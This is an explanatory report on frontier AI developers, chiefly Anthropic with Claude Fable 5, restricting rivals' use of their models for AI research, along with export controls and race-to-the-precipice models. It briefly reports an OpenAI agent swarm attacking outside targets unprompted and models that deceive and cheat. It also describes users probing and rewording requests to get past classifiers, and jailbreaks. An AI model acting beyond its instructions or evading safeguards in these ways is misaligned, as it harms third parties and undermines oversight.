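# Denying Rivals the Use of AI for AI Research: Safety and Power Concentration

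## What denying rivals AI-accelerated research means

A frontier developer is a company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, that trains AI models at or near the highest capability anyone has reached. These companies sell access to their models and also use them in-house to automate AI research, the research and engineering that produces better AI systems. In June 2026, the newsletter Transformer wrote in *A Fable about the future of power* that "today's best model is the key tool for building tomorrow's".

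Denial here means any step by which a developer or a government stops others from using a model for AI research, while the developer may keep using it. People in the field had predicted such refusals for years. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with filters against use in frontier AI development, and the argument is now about an existing practice.

### How developers build a frontier model

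A language model is a mathematical function with a huge number of adjustable values, called parameters or weights, which are set by training. In pretraining, the model predicts the next fragment of text across an enormous collection, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to improve later predictions. This occupies thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months. In post-training, developers show the model examples of good answers and have it attempt tasks, such as programming problems, while the algorithm reinforces whatever led to success. Anthropic trained Fable 5 on public internet text, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models, according to its *System Card* (2026), the technical report that accompanied the release. Models were therefore already helping to make new models by supplying some of the training data.

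The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that capability gains come increasingly from post-training and from letting a model use more computing power while it answers, though bigger pretraining runs still help. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, divides a frontier company's work more finely, into more than sixty tasks under six headings: deciding what to work on, designing, building code and datasets, running things, analyzing results, and communicating them.

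Most AI research happens outside the big training run. A researcher who thinks a change to the training recipe will help has to write the code, try it on a small model, and check whether the gain survives at larger scale before arguing for including it in the next flagship. Epoch AI has noted that experiments take up most of what AI companies spend on computing. The process therefore needs both skilled labor and chips. A borrowed model supplies only labor, so a rival that is short of chips stays short however good the model is.

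### What the models now do

The most detailed account from inside a frontier company is OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), for which the company counted the hours that its coding agents ran. An agent is a model that works through a task over many steps, using tools such as a code editor. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labor. In January, most of the agents' effort had gone into research and infrastructure code. That work kept growing, as did technical help and the monitoring of training runs, which means watching a run in progress, noticing problems, and getting it back on course. Agents have also become so good at fixing broken research infrastructure that one team has stopped holding office hours for stuck colleagues.

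Agents help more with some tasks than others. In a follow-up that November, OpenAI estimated that agents succeeded without human intervention 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task*, 2026). High-level planning was a tiny share of agents' output in the September data. People at OpenAI still set priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up or stop.

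Having the best model, and not merely a good one, matters because a modest step in capability can move a whole category of work from people to machines. Transformer quoted Nat McAleese of Anthropic as saying that Claude Opus 4.5 could barely code, that its successor was just about useful, and that he had hardly written a line of code himself since Fable. His account illustrates the shift, but he is one employee praising his employer's product, so it proves little about the size of the effect.

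Uplift is how much faster research goes with a given model than with no AI. Marginal uplift is how much faster it goes with the withheld model than with the best model still available. A hypothetical project might take twelve months with no AI, six with the withheld model, and eight with a substitute that anyone can buy. The withheld model's uplift is 2, but its marginal uplift is 8/6, or about 1.33, so denial delays the rival by two months, not six. A lot of confusion in the debate comes from quoting uplift when marginal uplift is the relevant measure.

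A developer's lead is how much sooner it reaches a given capability than the next developer. Some researchers expect a software intelligence explosion, in which better AI software speeds up the research that improves it, without more chips. If they are right, a two-month lead could amount to far more than two months of progress at today's pace.

### The means of denial

Developers and governments have several ways to refuse, set out here roughly from weakest to strongest.

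| Means | Whom it shuts out | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | Customers who build competing models and keep their word | The developer |
| Account and regional bans | Particular customers, or everyone in a country | The developer |
| Classifiers with fallback | Anyone whose request touches a restricted topic | The developer |
| Access for vetted users only | Everyone the developer has not approved | The developer, at times with a government |
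| Keeping a model internal | Everyone outside the company | The developer |
| Export control | Foreign nationals, or whomever the order names | A government |

Contract terms are easy to write, but they mostly restrain customers who honor them. Anthropic already forbade customers to use Claude to develop competing models, and it added a technical barrier to avoid accelerating "the actors most willing to violate these terms". Bans are more effective, since the developer can close an account or refuse service to a whole country. But bans depend on identifying the customer, and a determined laboratory can come back under another name or through a reseller.

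A developer can also screen requests with a classifier, a separate AI system that flags those on restricted topics. A weaker model then answers the flagged requests, which is called fallback. The classifiers on Fable 5 cover, among other things, software for pretraining, software that spreads one training run over many chips, and the design of AI chips. A user who asks for help with these in the Claude app gets an answer from the older Opus 4.8, with a notice. Opus 4.8 is also a good model, so the user loses only the difference in quality between the two. At launch, Anthropic had planned to weaken the answers without telling anyone, but it reversed this after protests (Fortune, 2026). Classifiers also flag harmless requests. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" set off the biology filter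 in the week of the release.

Fable 5 also has a classifier against distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation copies what a model can already do, while a laboratory that uses a model to debug its training code gets help with its research without copying the model's abilities. A developer could block either use without blocking the other, and the arguments for blocking each are different.

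Under vetted access, nobody can use a model by default, and each user needs approval. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable 5 but with some of the safeguards lifted, only to partners who defend critical software. The company has since committed to a similar route for professional biologists. In a later post on Fable's filters, it acknowledged that they still send these biologists to a weaker model. Doing the same for AI research would require someone to decide which laboratories are safe enough to help, and the obvious candidate is the model's developer, which competes with them.

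A developer can also choose not to sell the model. Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, whether or not it also sells the model. If the developer only deploys the model internally, outsiders may not know it exists. In 2025, the researchers interviewed for Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* doubted that companies were withholding much better systems, because investors reward a visible technical edge. This might not last, according to Tom Davidson of the research nonprofit Forethought, because keeping the newest model private could be more profitable than selling it once internal AI drives most of a company's progress.

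The last of these means, export control, belongs to governments. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the country, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could comply only by switching both models off for all customers. By Anthropic's account, the worry was a jailbreak, a trick for getting around a model's safeguards, and had nothing to do with AI research. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the government let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos again in late June. The Commerce Department then dropped its license requirement once Anthropic had agreed to security commitments, according to The Next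 Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. The episode is a poor example of denial in one respect, because the order restricted the leader along with everyone else. It still shows why export control is one of the stronger means, since a company can quickly loosen its own filter but cannot waive a government's order.

Denying rivals AI-accelerated research limits their supply of machine labor, whereas the older policy of export controls on chips limits their hardware. Export controls are part of compute governance, the control of AI development through the chips and data centers it needs.

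### Whom denial reaches

"Rivals" covers groups with little in common, and an argument that works for one can fail for the next.

Near-equal rivals have strong models of their own. OpenAI's researchers work with OpenAI's agents, so losing access to Claude sets them back by at most the difference between two frontier models. This limits how much denial can slow the race, because it has the least effect on the companies closest to the front. Denial would have more effect on them if one developer pulled clearly ahead.

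Trailing companies stand to lose more if they are denied the best model, since their own models are worse substitutes. They are also usually short of chips, which limits what they could do with a better model. Epoch AI has pointed out that this shortage pushes them toward risky ideas that save computing power, while richer laboratories tend to stay with methods they trust. Denying trailing companies the best model could therefore remove some of the more unusual research in the field, and the gain in safety is doubtful.

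For foreign laboratories, the argument is about national security. Transformer reported that Anthropic has said it does not want "foreign adversaries" to use Claude to erode America's advantage. In the system card, Anthropic gave a different reason, which was that it did not want to speed up developers whose systems pose similar risks "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". The first reason applies to a careful laboratory abroad but not to a reckless one in California, and the second applies the other way round.

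Open-weight developers publish models whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Nobody can recall such a model, and users can remove its safeguards, so the case for not helping to build a dangerous one is comparatively strong. But open-weight models are also what other groups use when a developer denies them access to its own model. Slowing open-weight development leaves all of those groups with weaker alternatives to the withheld model, which makes refusing them access more effective.

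Academics and independent safety researchers mostly lack the chips to train a frontier model, so slowing them barely affects the race. A filter that works by topic catches them anyway because it has trouble distinguishing a professor's training code from a competitor's. Understanding AI reported that critics of the Fable 5 restriction feared it would stop academics from testing the model or doing research in the public interest. Anthropic replied, in effect, that the filters are narrow and should not affect the vast majority of AI research. If the critics are right, denial stops some people from checking the leader's claims, which counts against denial on safety grounds too.

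One laboratory can belong to several groups. A Chinese company that trails the frontier and publishes its model weights belongs to three, and people arguing for or against excluding it often switch from one reason to another without noticing.

### Safety and power

The debate conflates two questions. One is whether denying rivals AI-accelerated research lowers the risk of catastrophe, for instance from AI systems that escape human control or help someone build weapons of mass destruction. The other is whether it shifts power to the leader.

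Denying rivals AI-accelerated research can both improve safety and concentrate power, so evidence for one effect does not refute the other. Suppose denial extends a lead from three months to nine. The leader could spend the extra six months testing its systems before going further, with less fear that a careless competitor will overtake it. During those same months, it would also have capabilities that nobody else could match.

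If a leader denies its rivals access and uses its longer lead to go faster, it gains power without making anyone safer. Denying access to a small, reckless laboratory might lower the risk without changing the balance of power between the large companies. If good substitutes are sold everywhere, denial may have almost no effect.

Power concentration means a small group gaining control over others that those others cannot contest or reverse. A shift of power can fall short of that, since a company can be ahead for a year and still answer to courts, customers and legislatures. Some people consider an irreversible seizure of control itself a catastrophe. For them, the questions of risk and power partly overlap, because a large enough shift of power would count as a risk.

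Knowing the leader's motives would not settle much. The newsletter Transformer quoted an observer who said that what Anthropic would do out of sincere concern for safety often looks just like what it would do to entrench itself. The newsletter's own view was that motive should not matter, and that people should ask who gets to decide on access.

Defenders of denial argue that the world is most likely to get through the development of very powerful AI without disaster if the leader has a secure lead and fewer laboratories are at the frontier. Critics argue that denial gives one company an advantage nobody elected it to have and blocks outside research that could hold it accountable. Others argue that if automated AI research is dangerous enough to forbid to rivals, the same limits must apply to the leader's own use of its models.

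## The Claude Fable 5 restriction and other refusals of access

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a 319-page system card. In section 1.5, the company disclosed that it had deliberately made the model worse at helping outsiders build frontier models and would not tell them when the restriction applied. Within two days it had apologized and promised to make the restriction visible. The next day, the US government forced the model offline for an unrelated reason. Anthropic still listed the restriction in its documentation in late November.

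### The hidden version

At launch, Fable 5 openly fell back to a weaker model for requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation. For frontier model development, Anthropic wrote that the safeguards "will not be visible to the user" and that Fable 5 "will not fall back to a different model". The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted the passage in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* the day after the release, before Anthropic rewrote it.

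Anthropic named three methods for weakening the answers. Prompt modification changes the text that reaches the model, for example by adding an instruction the user never sees. Steering vectors are sets of numbers added to the model's internal signals to push its behavior in a chosen direction. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small number of extra weights and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. With any of these, the user would still get an answer from Fable 5, but a worse one than the model could have given. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by thezvi, reproduces a passage in which Anthropic added that Claude would "still respond helpfully" and that the company expected little other change in the model's behavior.

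Anthropic estimated that the measures would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. It offered these numbers as reassurance, and they are reassuring for ordinary programmers, but they are a poor measure of how much the restriction matters. Only a few organizations train frontier models, so a filter that affected all of them and nobody else would also affect a tiny share of traffic.

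Anthropic's main reason was safety. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quoted the passage, which opens by referring to the company's February 2026 Risk Report and its worry about speeding up AI development in general, and less careful developers in particular. Anthropic admitted that it was "uncertain about the severity of these risks", but pointed to "the ability of recent models to accelerate their own development" as the reason for acting now.

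That fits a little awkwardly with the rest of the card. Anthropic judged that the new model did not reach its formal threshold for models that could fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large research teams. The model did not seem close to replacing the company's own researchers, and Anthropic saw no sustained doubling of its pace of progress that it could attribute to AI. So it began restricting rivals at a level of capability that it did not consider alarming in its own hands. The two judgments can both be right, since even a modest speedup could be harmful if it went to a careless laboratory. But the card's chapters give different impressions of how dangerous AI-accelerated research already is.

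Anthropic had also assessed the risk that a misaligned Claude, being generally available, might undermine research at other large AI developers. The hidden safeguard deliberately undermined such research in a mild way. Anthropic evidently noticed the connection, because the chapter of the original card containing this assessment had a footnote about the alignment of models with the safeguard. The company deleted the footnote after changing the safeguard's design.

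### Backlash and apology

*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that protests began within hours of the release. They came from researchers who work on open models, policy experts, former Anthropic employees, and AI safety specialists who usually side with the company. Some objected to any restriction on AI research, but most of the anger was about the concealment. Anyone using Fable 5 as first released for machine learning had to wonder whether a poor answer was deliberate rather than an ordinary mistake, even though the filter never affected the great majority of them.

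By the afternoon of 10 June, Anthropic had told Fortune that it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and would make the safeguards visible. Its developer account then gave a fuller explanation, which *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduced. The account said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. It said a hidden one "can be targeted more narrowly", so Anthropic could release the model quickly with very few false alarms.

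The engineering argument for not telling users when the filter fires is sound, though limited. If a laboratory asks for help with a pretraining pipeline and gets a notice that a weaker model has answered, it knows that the request triggered the filter and can reword it until the notice stops appearing. The developer then has to flag a wider range of requests, including more innocent ones. It can keep the range narrow if users never learn that the filter has fired. Accordingly, when Anthropic gave way and agreed to notify users, it warned that they might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

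The argument leaves out the effect on everyone's trust in the other 99.97% of answers. It also depends on the target not noticing, but a well-equipped laboratory could run the same task through Fable 5 and a competing model and compare the results.

In the revised card, dated 11 June in its changelog, section 1.5 describes "classifiers that trigger when they detect topics related to" a list of subjects, including "accelerating frontier AI development". The examples of restricted work stayed the same. Some other wording changes attracted less notice. Anthropic originally promised that the measures "will not affect the vast majority of coding work", while the revised card reads that they "should not impact the vast majority of AI development or research". This is a bigger claim, because it covers AI work specifically rather than coding in general, but "should not" is weaker than "will not".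 Anthropic also removed the estimates of 0.03% and 0.1% from the section without replacing them. Its launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), gives only a combined rate for all of its safeguards, under 5% of sessions. Most of that presumably comes from cybersecurity and biology, so it is no guide to how often the AI-development filter triggers.

### The restriction that remained

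Anthropic continued to refuse requests in this category, but did so more openly. Willison welcomed the change but thought it would have been much better to drop the category altogether.

Anthropic now handles blocked requests differently in the Claude apps and the API. In the apps, an Opus model automatically answers instead. A company that connects its own software to Claude through the API gets a refusal by default, with a label for the reason, but it can set up a retry on a weaker model. The label for AI development is "frontier_llm". In the June 2026 edition of its developer guide, *Refusals and fallback*, Anthropic defined the label as covering requests that could assist "the development of competing AI models", and acknowledged that harmless machine learning work can also trigger it.

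"Competing" is a different test from the one in the system card. By June, Anthropic had given the public three justifications for one filter:

- In the system card, it worried about developers who might build equally dangerous models with weaker safeguards.
- In its developer documentation, and in part in its statement to the press, it relied on its commercial terms, which forbid customers to build competing models. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, reports the company's view that such terms are standard across the industry.
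- To the same reporter, it cited national security, and specifically the American and allied edge in advanced chips and the software that runs them. A spokesperson's example of the danger was someone using Claude for "optimizing chips developed by those adversaries".

The safety and national security reasons each apply to only some rivals. The commercial terms cover everyone who builds a competing model, whether careful or careless, foreign or domestic. They match the classifier most closely, because it filters requests by topic and not by who sends them. Another chapter heading in the system card also calls the measures "competitive use safeguards". The filter as built does not depend on the safety reason being true. None of this proves that the safety reason is insincere, since a company that held it sincerely might still choose a blunt filter because it cannot tell who is careful.

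The lack of any exemption for AI research supports the same conclusion. A security team or life sciences laboratory that is repeatedly blocked by Fable's filters can apply to Anthropic for verification and get looser ones. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for its newest model, describes both of these programs but none for AI research.

### Whether it still applies

The restriction on AI development still applied to Fable 5.1, but a reader of the model's system card, dated 1 September 2026, could easily miss this. The introduction describes the model's extra safeguards with examples from biology and cybersecurity alone. A footnote about 110 pages later shows that the restriction remained. Anthropic had run simulated conversations with all of its classifiers switched on to see how the finished product behaves, and it sent the conversations stopped by "biology- and AI R&D-related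 blocks" to Claude Opus 5.

The same test suggests that vetted customers may face the restriction too. Anthropic ran Mythos 5.1, the version for approved users, with every classifier except the cybersecurity ones and with no fallback, so a flagged conversation could end. If customers get the same configuration, a partner Anthropic trusts with dangerous cybersecurity work still cannot use the model to build a pretraining pipeline.

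The evidence on whether Opus 5 has this restriction is indirect. The later edition of Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, as of late November, still lists the "frontier_llm" category, and the guide covers Fable 5, Fable 5.1, Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and two smaller models. However, Anthropic sets safeguards separately for each model and topic, and the guide doesn't list which categories apply to which model. Opus 5 took over the AI-research conversations that Fable 5.1 had to drop, so any restriction on Opus 5 is probably looser than the one on Fable 5.1.

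The restriction probably still applies to Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, but neither the launch announcement nor the product page confirms it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable as having strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, and the product page names the same two fields. The page also promotes the model for machine learning research, including "research loops where the goal is to measure, try something, and improve". This could mean that Anthropic has dropped the restriction, but it is probably weak evidence. Anthropic also left AI development out of the introduction to the 5.1 card, when the restriction was in force, and much machine learning research has nothing to do with training a frontier model.

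Anthropic has made the filter more expensive to test. In June, a customer paid nothing for a request that Fable 5 refused before producing any output, and the refusal did not count against the customer's usage limits. By November it did count, and Anthropic was charging for refusals in the "frontier_llm" category, as it was for biology, in order to "disrupt attempts to circumvent Anthropic's safeguards at scale". The charge partly addresses the probing problem that had led the company to hide the filter, but it is a weak deterrent for short requests. The guide's example of a refused request is 412 tokens long (a token is a fragment of text, often a short word). At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, that request would cost about 0.4 cents, which a laboratory with a training budget in the millions would hardly notice. The charge would add up faster for someone probing with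 whole code repositories.

Anthropic chose these categories for billing because, as of September, it had measured few false positives in them. If the measurement is accurate, the company developed a visible filter with few false positives in about three months, and it gave up less by abandoning secrecy than its June statement implied. But Anthropic did not publish the measurement, and a small number of false positives may still be a large share of the requests that researchers make about training large models.

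### The government takes the model offline

The visible filter had only just started running when the export-control directive of 12 June cut off every customer's access to Fable 5. Bove notes an earlier Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted the administration's requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

The government lifted the controls on the evening of 30 June, 18 days after the shutdown, and customers got Fable 5 back the next day, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his office had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". By then, Anthropic had added a classifier that, in over 99% of cases, blocks the jailbreak that prompted the order, according to Poireault's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (2026).

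The company also promised to give federal authorities its frontier models for testing before release and to assign research teams to the government's security concerns. It would develop a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The commitments that Bove reports concern misuse and security testing, and none covers the filter on AI development, which came back with the model. Axios found it unclear what Anthropic had changed to address the original concern about foreign nationals.

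The directive refused access on a larger scale than any company had attempted, and the government also restricted another developer's release that month. In late June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small set of approved customers, after a request from the government. A rival laboratory outside that set would have been shut out of GPT-5.6 as well, although nobody gave slowing AI research as the reason.

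### Earlier refusals

Before June 2026, developers mostly refused access based on who the customer was rather than the topic of the request, usually under a clause in the contract. OpenAI's terms forbid customers to use its models' output to develop competing models, and Google's terms for its Gemini API contain a similar ban, which supports Anthropic's remark that its own clause is standard. These bans are broad enough that a company that fine-tunes a small chatbot on a larger model's answers may well be breaking one, but developers have seldom enforced them in public.

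Refusals by country came next. OpenAI began blocking API traffic from China in July 2024. Anthropic does not sell Claude there either. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* gives national security as the reason and extends the refusal to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. Until 5 September 2025, a Chinese company could get Claude through a subsidiary in, say, Singapore. On that date, Anthropic announced that it would refuse any business more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in a country where it does not sell Claude, partly because such companies could use Claude to advance their own AI development. Some Chinese laboratories have since bought access through resellers with networks of fraudulent accounts.

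Anthropic has also denied access to American competitors. In June 2025 it cut off most of its direct supply of Claude to Windsurf, a coding tool that OpenAI was then expected to buy. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, told TechCrunch that it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI.

Two months later, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's own access to the Claude API, Wired reported on 1 August 2025. An Anthropic spokesperson said that OpenAI's technical staff had been using Anthropic's coding tools ahead of the launch of GPT-5, in breach of the terms. OpenAI answered that testing other companies' models is normal industry practice, and that its own API remained open to Anthropic. Anthropic said that it would still let OpenAI use Claude for benchmarking and safety evaluations. It could make that exception because it knew who the customer was and could ask what the access was for, whereas a classifier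 given only the text of a request has much less information.

In January 2026, engineers at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, found that Claude had stopped responding in Cursor, a coding tool that offers models from several developers. xAI co-founder Tony Wu told staff in a memo, made public by the journalist Kylie Robison, that Cursor had attributed the change to a new policy Anthropic was enforcing against all its major competitors. Wu's account of the policy is second-hand, but he was describing the effect on his own company directly. He expected xAI to lose productivity, and thought this would also push it to build its own coding models.

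## The case that denial makes the race safer

The safety argument for denial has five premises. The first three are that the best model speeds up AI research, that some of the developers who would use it that way have weaker safeguards than the company that built it, and that withholding the model slows them down. The last two are that fewer developers at the frontier and a longer lead give the leader time for safety work, and that the leader will spend the time on that work.

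Each premise sounds reasonable, but the argument depends on all of them. Someone who thought each was 80% likely, independently of the rest, would put the chance that they all hold at about one in three. That estimate is a bit low, because the premises are matters of degree. A model can speed up research a little, and a leader can spend part of its lead on safety, so a premise that is only partly true may reduce the benefit without eliminating it.

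In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive stated the first premise strongly, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI had become better at building the next generation of AI (Amodei, 2026). It is harder to say how much of that speed a rival would lose by switching to the second-best model.

Most of the published evidence for the second premise concerns China. Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper from May 2026, reports that only 3 of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of last year, and that none had disclosed evaluations for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. The paper also cites a US government test in which DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. These percentages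 measure how readily a model helps a malicious user, which is only loosely related to whether its developer could keep control of a system that automates research.

The evidence that Anthropic's American rivals are less careful than Anthropic is weaker. A swarm of OpenAI's agents had recently attacked outside targets without being asked to. Amodei wrote that every frontier company should act as if the incident had been its own, and that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

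### Anthropic's reasoning before Fable 5

The wording about "commensurate safeguards" that Anthropic later used to justify the Fable 5 filter comes from section 6.1 of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February. The company listed three ways it might be "accelerating other AI developers in building powerful AI systems", even if it kept the direct risks of its own models low:

- Other developers could distill its models.
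- They could get hold of its intellectual property, or work out how to improve their own models by studying Claude.
- Anthropic's commercial success could draw investment into the field, and its orders for computing power could lead suppliers to build more.

The filter on frontier development blocks customers from using Claude to do AI research. The February report did not list that route; Anthropic added it as a concern in June. No filter can affect the third route on the February list.

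In the same section, Anthropic wrote that it "isn't obvious" whether accelerating AI development in general increases or reduces risk, and a footnote gives reasons on both sides. Faster progress leaves researchers less time to study systems that are capable enough to be informative but not yet dangerous, and to improve safeguards by trial and error. It also leaves the rest of the world less time to adapt and regulate. But it may preserve the lead of democracies over authoritarian governments. It also makes very advanced AI more likely to arrive through something like today's training methods, which Anthropic considers less prone than some alternatives to producing dangerous goals. And it may bring that AI about while chips are scarcer, which would make a sudden acceleration slower.

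Denial largely avoids the first of those counterarguments, because it can slow authoritarian rivals while democracies keep their lead. The other two apply to anything that delays the field as a whole. In June, then, Anthropic cited a report in which it had not decided whether acceleration was bad overall. Its narrower worry, about helping careless developers in particular, is easier to defend.

Section 6.2 of the report explains why Anthropic thinks its place at the frontier does good. The company argues that a frontier developer can put extra effort into beneficial uses in areas such as the life sciences, education and healthcare. Such a developer can also work out safety practices under commercial pressure and make them cheap enough for others to copy, whereas an outside group "would simply be theorizing". Anthropic also says governments take its warnings more seriously because it builds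 some of the most capable models. Anthropic's examples include a technique for training models on written principles, methods for resisting jailbreaks, and its support for a California law on frontier AI. It adds that it does not think it must keep this position whatever the consequences.

These are stronger reasons for Anthropic to be at the frontier than to be far ahead, and the second benefit depends on there being other developers to copy its practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) gives part of the missing argument for a lead. He argues that a company has more influence over others' safety practices if it leads, but admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Denial could only partly solve this problem. A leader could keep its influence while giving rivals less help, but rivals and investors could still see what it has achieved and spend accordingly.

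### Three purposes of denial

People who defend denial on safety grounds may want any of three things, and the argument changes with the purpose.

Some people want all AI developers to slow down. Amodei believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, since today's models can deceive, cheat and attack computer systems, which gives researchers something to study. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones. He compares that to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He proposes starting with outside evaluators working inside the companies, followed by coordination among companies in democracies, and then coordination with authoritarian governments.

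Denial is poorly suited to slowing the frontier, because the leader sets the pace. The frontier would slow only if the leader slowed down once its rivals had fallen back. Even a rule that bound the leader might buy little time. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, considered a rule that would make everyone, including the developer, wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model for AI research. His median estimate is that this would delay fully automated AI research by about two months (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

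Others want to keep dangerous capabilities from hostile states. Anthropic's *2028* argues that the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months over China by tightening chip controls and stopping distillation. The company mainly fears automated repression and military advantage. If a Chinese laboratory had been the first to build a model like Claude Mythos Preview, which finds and combines software vulnerabilities by itself, the Chinese government could have used it against American infrastructure before anyone had a defense.

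The paper also argues on safety grounds that if Chinese laboratories are level with American ones or close behind, companies in both countries will feel pressure to release models without prudent testing, and governments will hesitate to regulate. The argument about hostile states does not depend on this one. It requires only that the hostile state should not have the capability, whether or not the leader does any extra safety work.

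A third group wants a lead that would later allow a pause. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would want American developers to go as slowly as they could without losing, while the United States tried to slow China down to gain time. Denial could be one way to do this. But he thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. A year gained by denial would help, but it would not be enough without a deal.

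The last two purposes conflict. A leader that pauses loses some of its lead each month, which someone who wants a permanent advantage over China would never accept. A policymaker could support denial today for both reasons but would have to choose between them once the lead was long enough to allow a pause.

### The race to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a mathematical version of the fourth premise. It models a race between n teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works with probability s, where s is the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

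A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity toward the rival. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability, μ, determines how much capability matters compared with corner-cutting. When μ is high, dropping precautions does little to help a team win.

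Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by a gap Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it only by choosing safety below s − Δ, so its AI would work with a probability of just under s − Δ. If the second team stays behind, it gets s(1 − e), the chance that the leader's AI works multiplied by what a rival's success is worth to the second team. It stays behind as long as s(1 − e) is at least s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader therefore takes precautions up to Δ/e, or complete precautions if the gap is at least as large as the enmity e.

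With an enmity of 0.8 and a gap of 0.2, the leader's safety is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, and the chance of disaster is 75%. To overtake, the second team would have to cut its safety to 0.05, which gives it an expected value of 0.05. Staying behind gives it 0.25 × 0.2, also 0.05, so it gains nothing by overtaking. If denial holds the second team back until the gap is 0.6, the leader's safety rises to 0.75 and the chance of disaster falls to 25%, reaching zero at a gap of 0.8.

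The paper's formulas also give the average risk over all the capabilities the teams might have. When teams know each other's capabilities and both μ and enmity are 1, the risk is n/(n + 1), or 67% for two teams and 83% for five. More teams raise the risk because the top two are likely to be closer in capability. But when each team knows only its own capability and μ is high, adding teams lowers the risk, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals.

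Lower enmity always reduces the risk. In the two-team case, halving it to 0.5 cuts the risk from 67% to 42%. More information, surprisingly, tends to increase the risk. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and μ at 2, the risk is zero if neither team knows even its own capability, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if each knows both. Knowing that a rival is just behind gives a team a reason to cut corners, and a team with no information can't react to how close the race is. When enmity and μ are both low, however, it can be safer for teams to know each other's capabilities than to know only their own.

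### How well the model fits denial

The model captures one part of the argument well. A leader with a close competitor cannot be careful without risking its lead, and denial can widen the gap. But when capabilities are known, only the gap between first and second place matters, so slowing the third- or fourth-placed laboratory changes nothing, and denial slows the second-placed laboratory least.

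The model also leaves out the second premise, that some developers have worse safeguards. Every team has the same preferences and differs only in capability, so the danger comes from the leader's fear of losing. In this respect the model probably understates the case for denial, because it assumes that the race ends with the first AI and the losers do no harm. In practice, a reckless laboratory that loses the race can still release something dangerous a year later.

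The model is also too optimistic in assuming that the leader uses its entire lead for safety, which follows because speed in the model is useful to the leader only for winning. This assumption is the fifth premise, so the model's result cannot count as evidence for it. A real company that is already winning still has reasons to move fast, because it has customers to serve and investors to satisfy. Whether leaders do use their leads for safety has to be checked against the historical record.

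### Later models

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), by Texas A&M University economist Li Gan, models a race from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company decides how much of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable. Arriving earlier brings rewards sooner and improves the company's odds of winning a commercial prize. A catastrophe would ruin all the companies, but each counts only its own share of the loss when it decides how fast to go.

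In Gan's baseline, the number of companies matters a great deal:

| Companies racing | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 28 months | 53% |
| Three | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five | 15 months | 81% |
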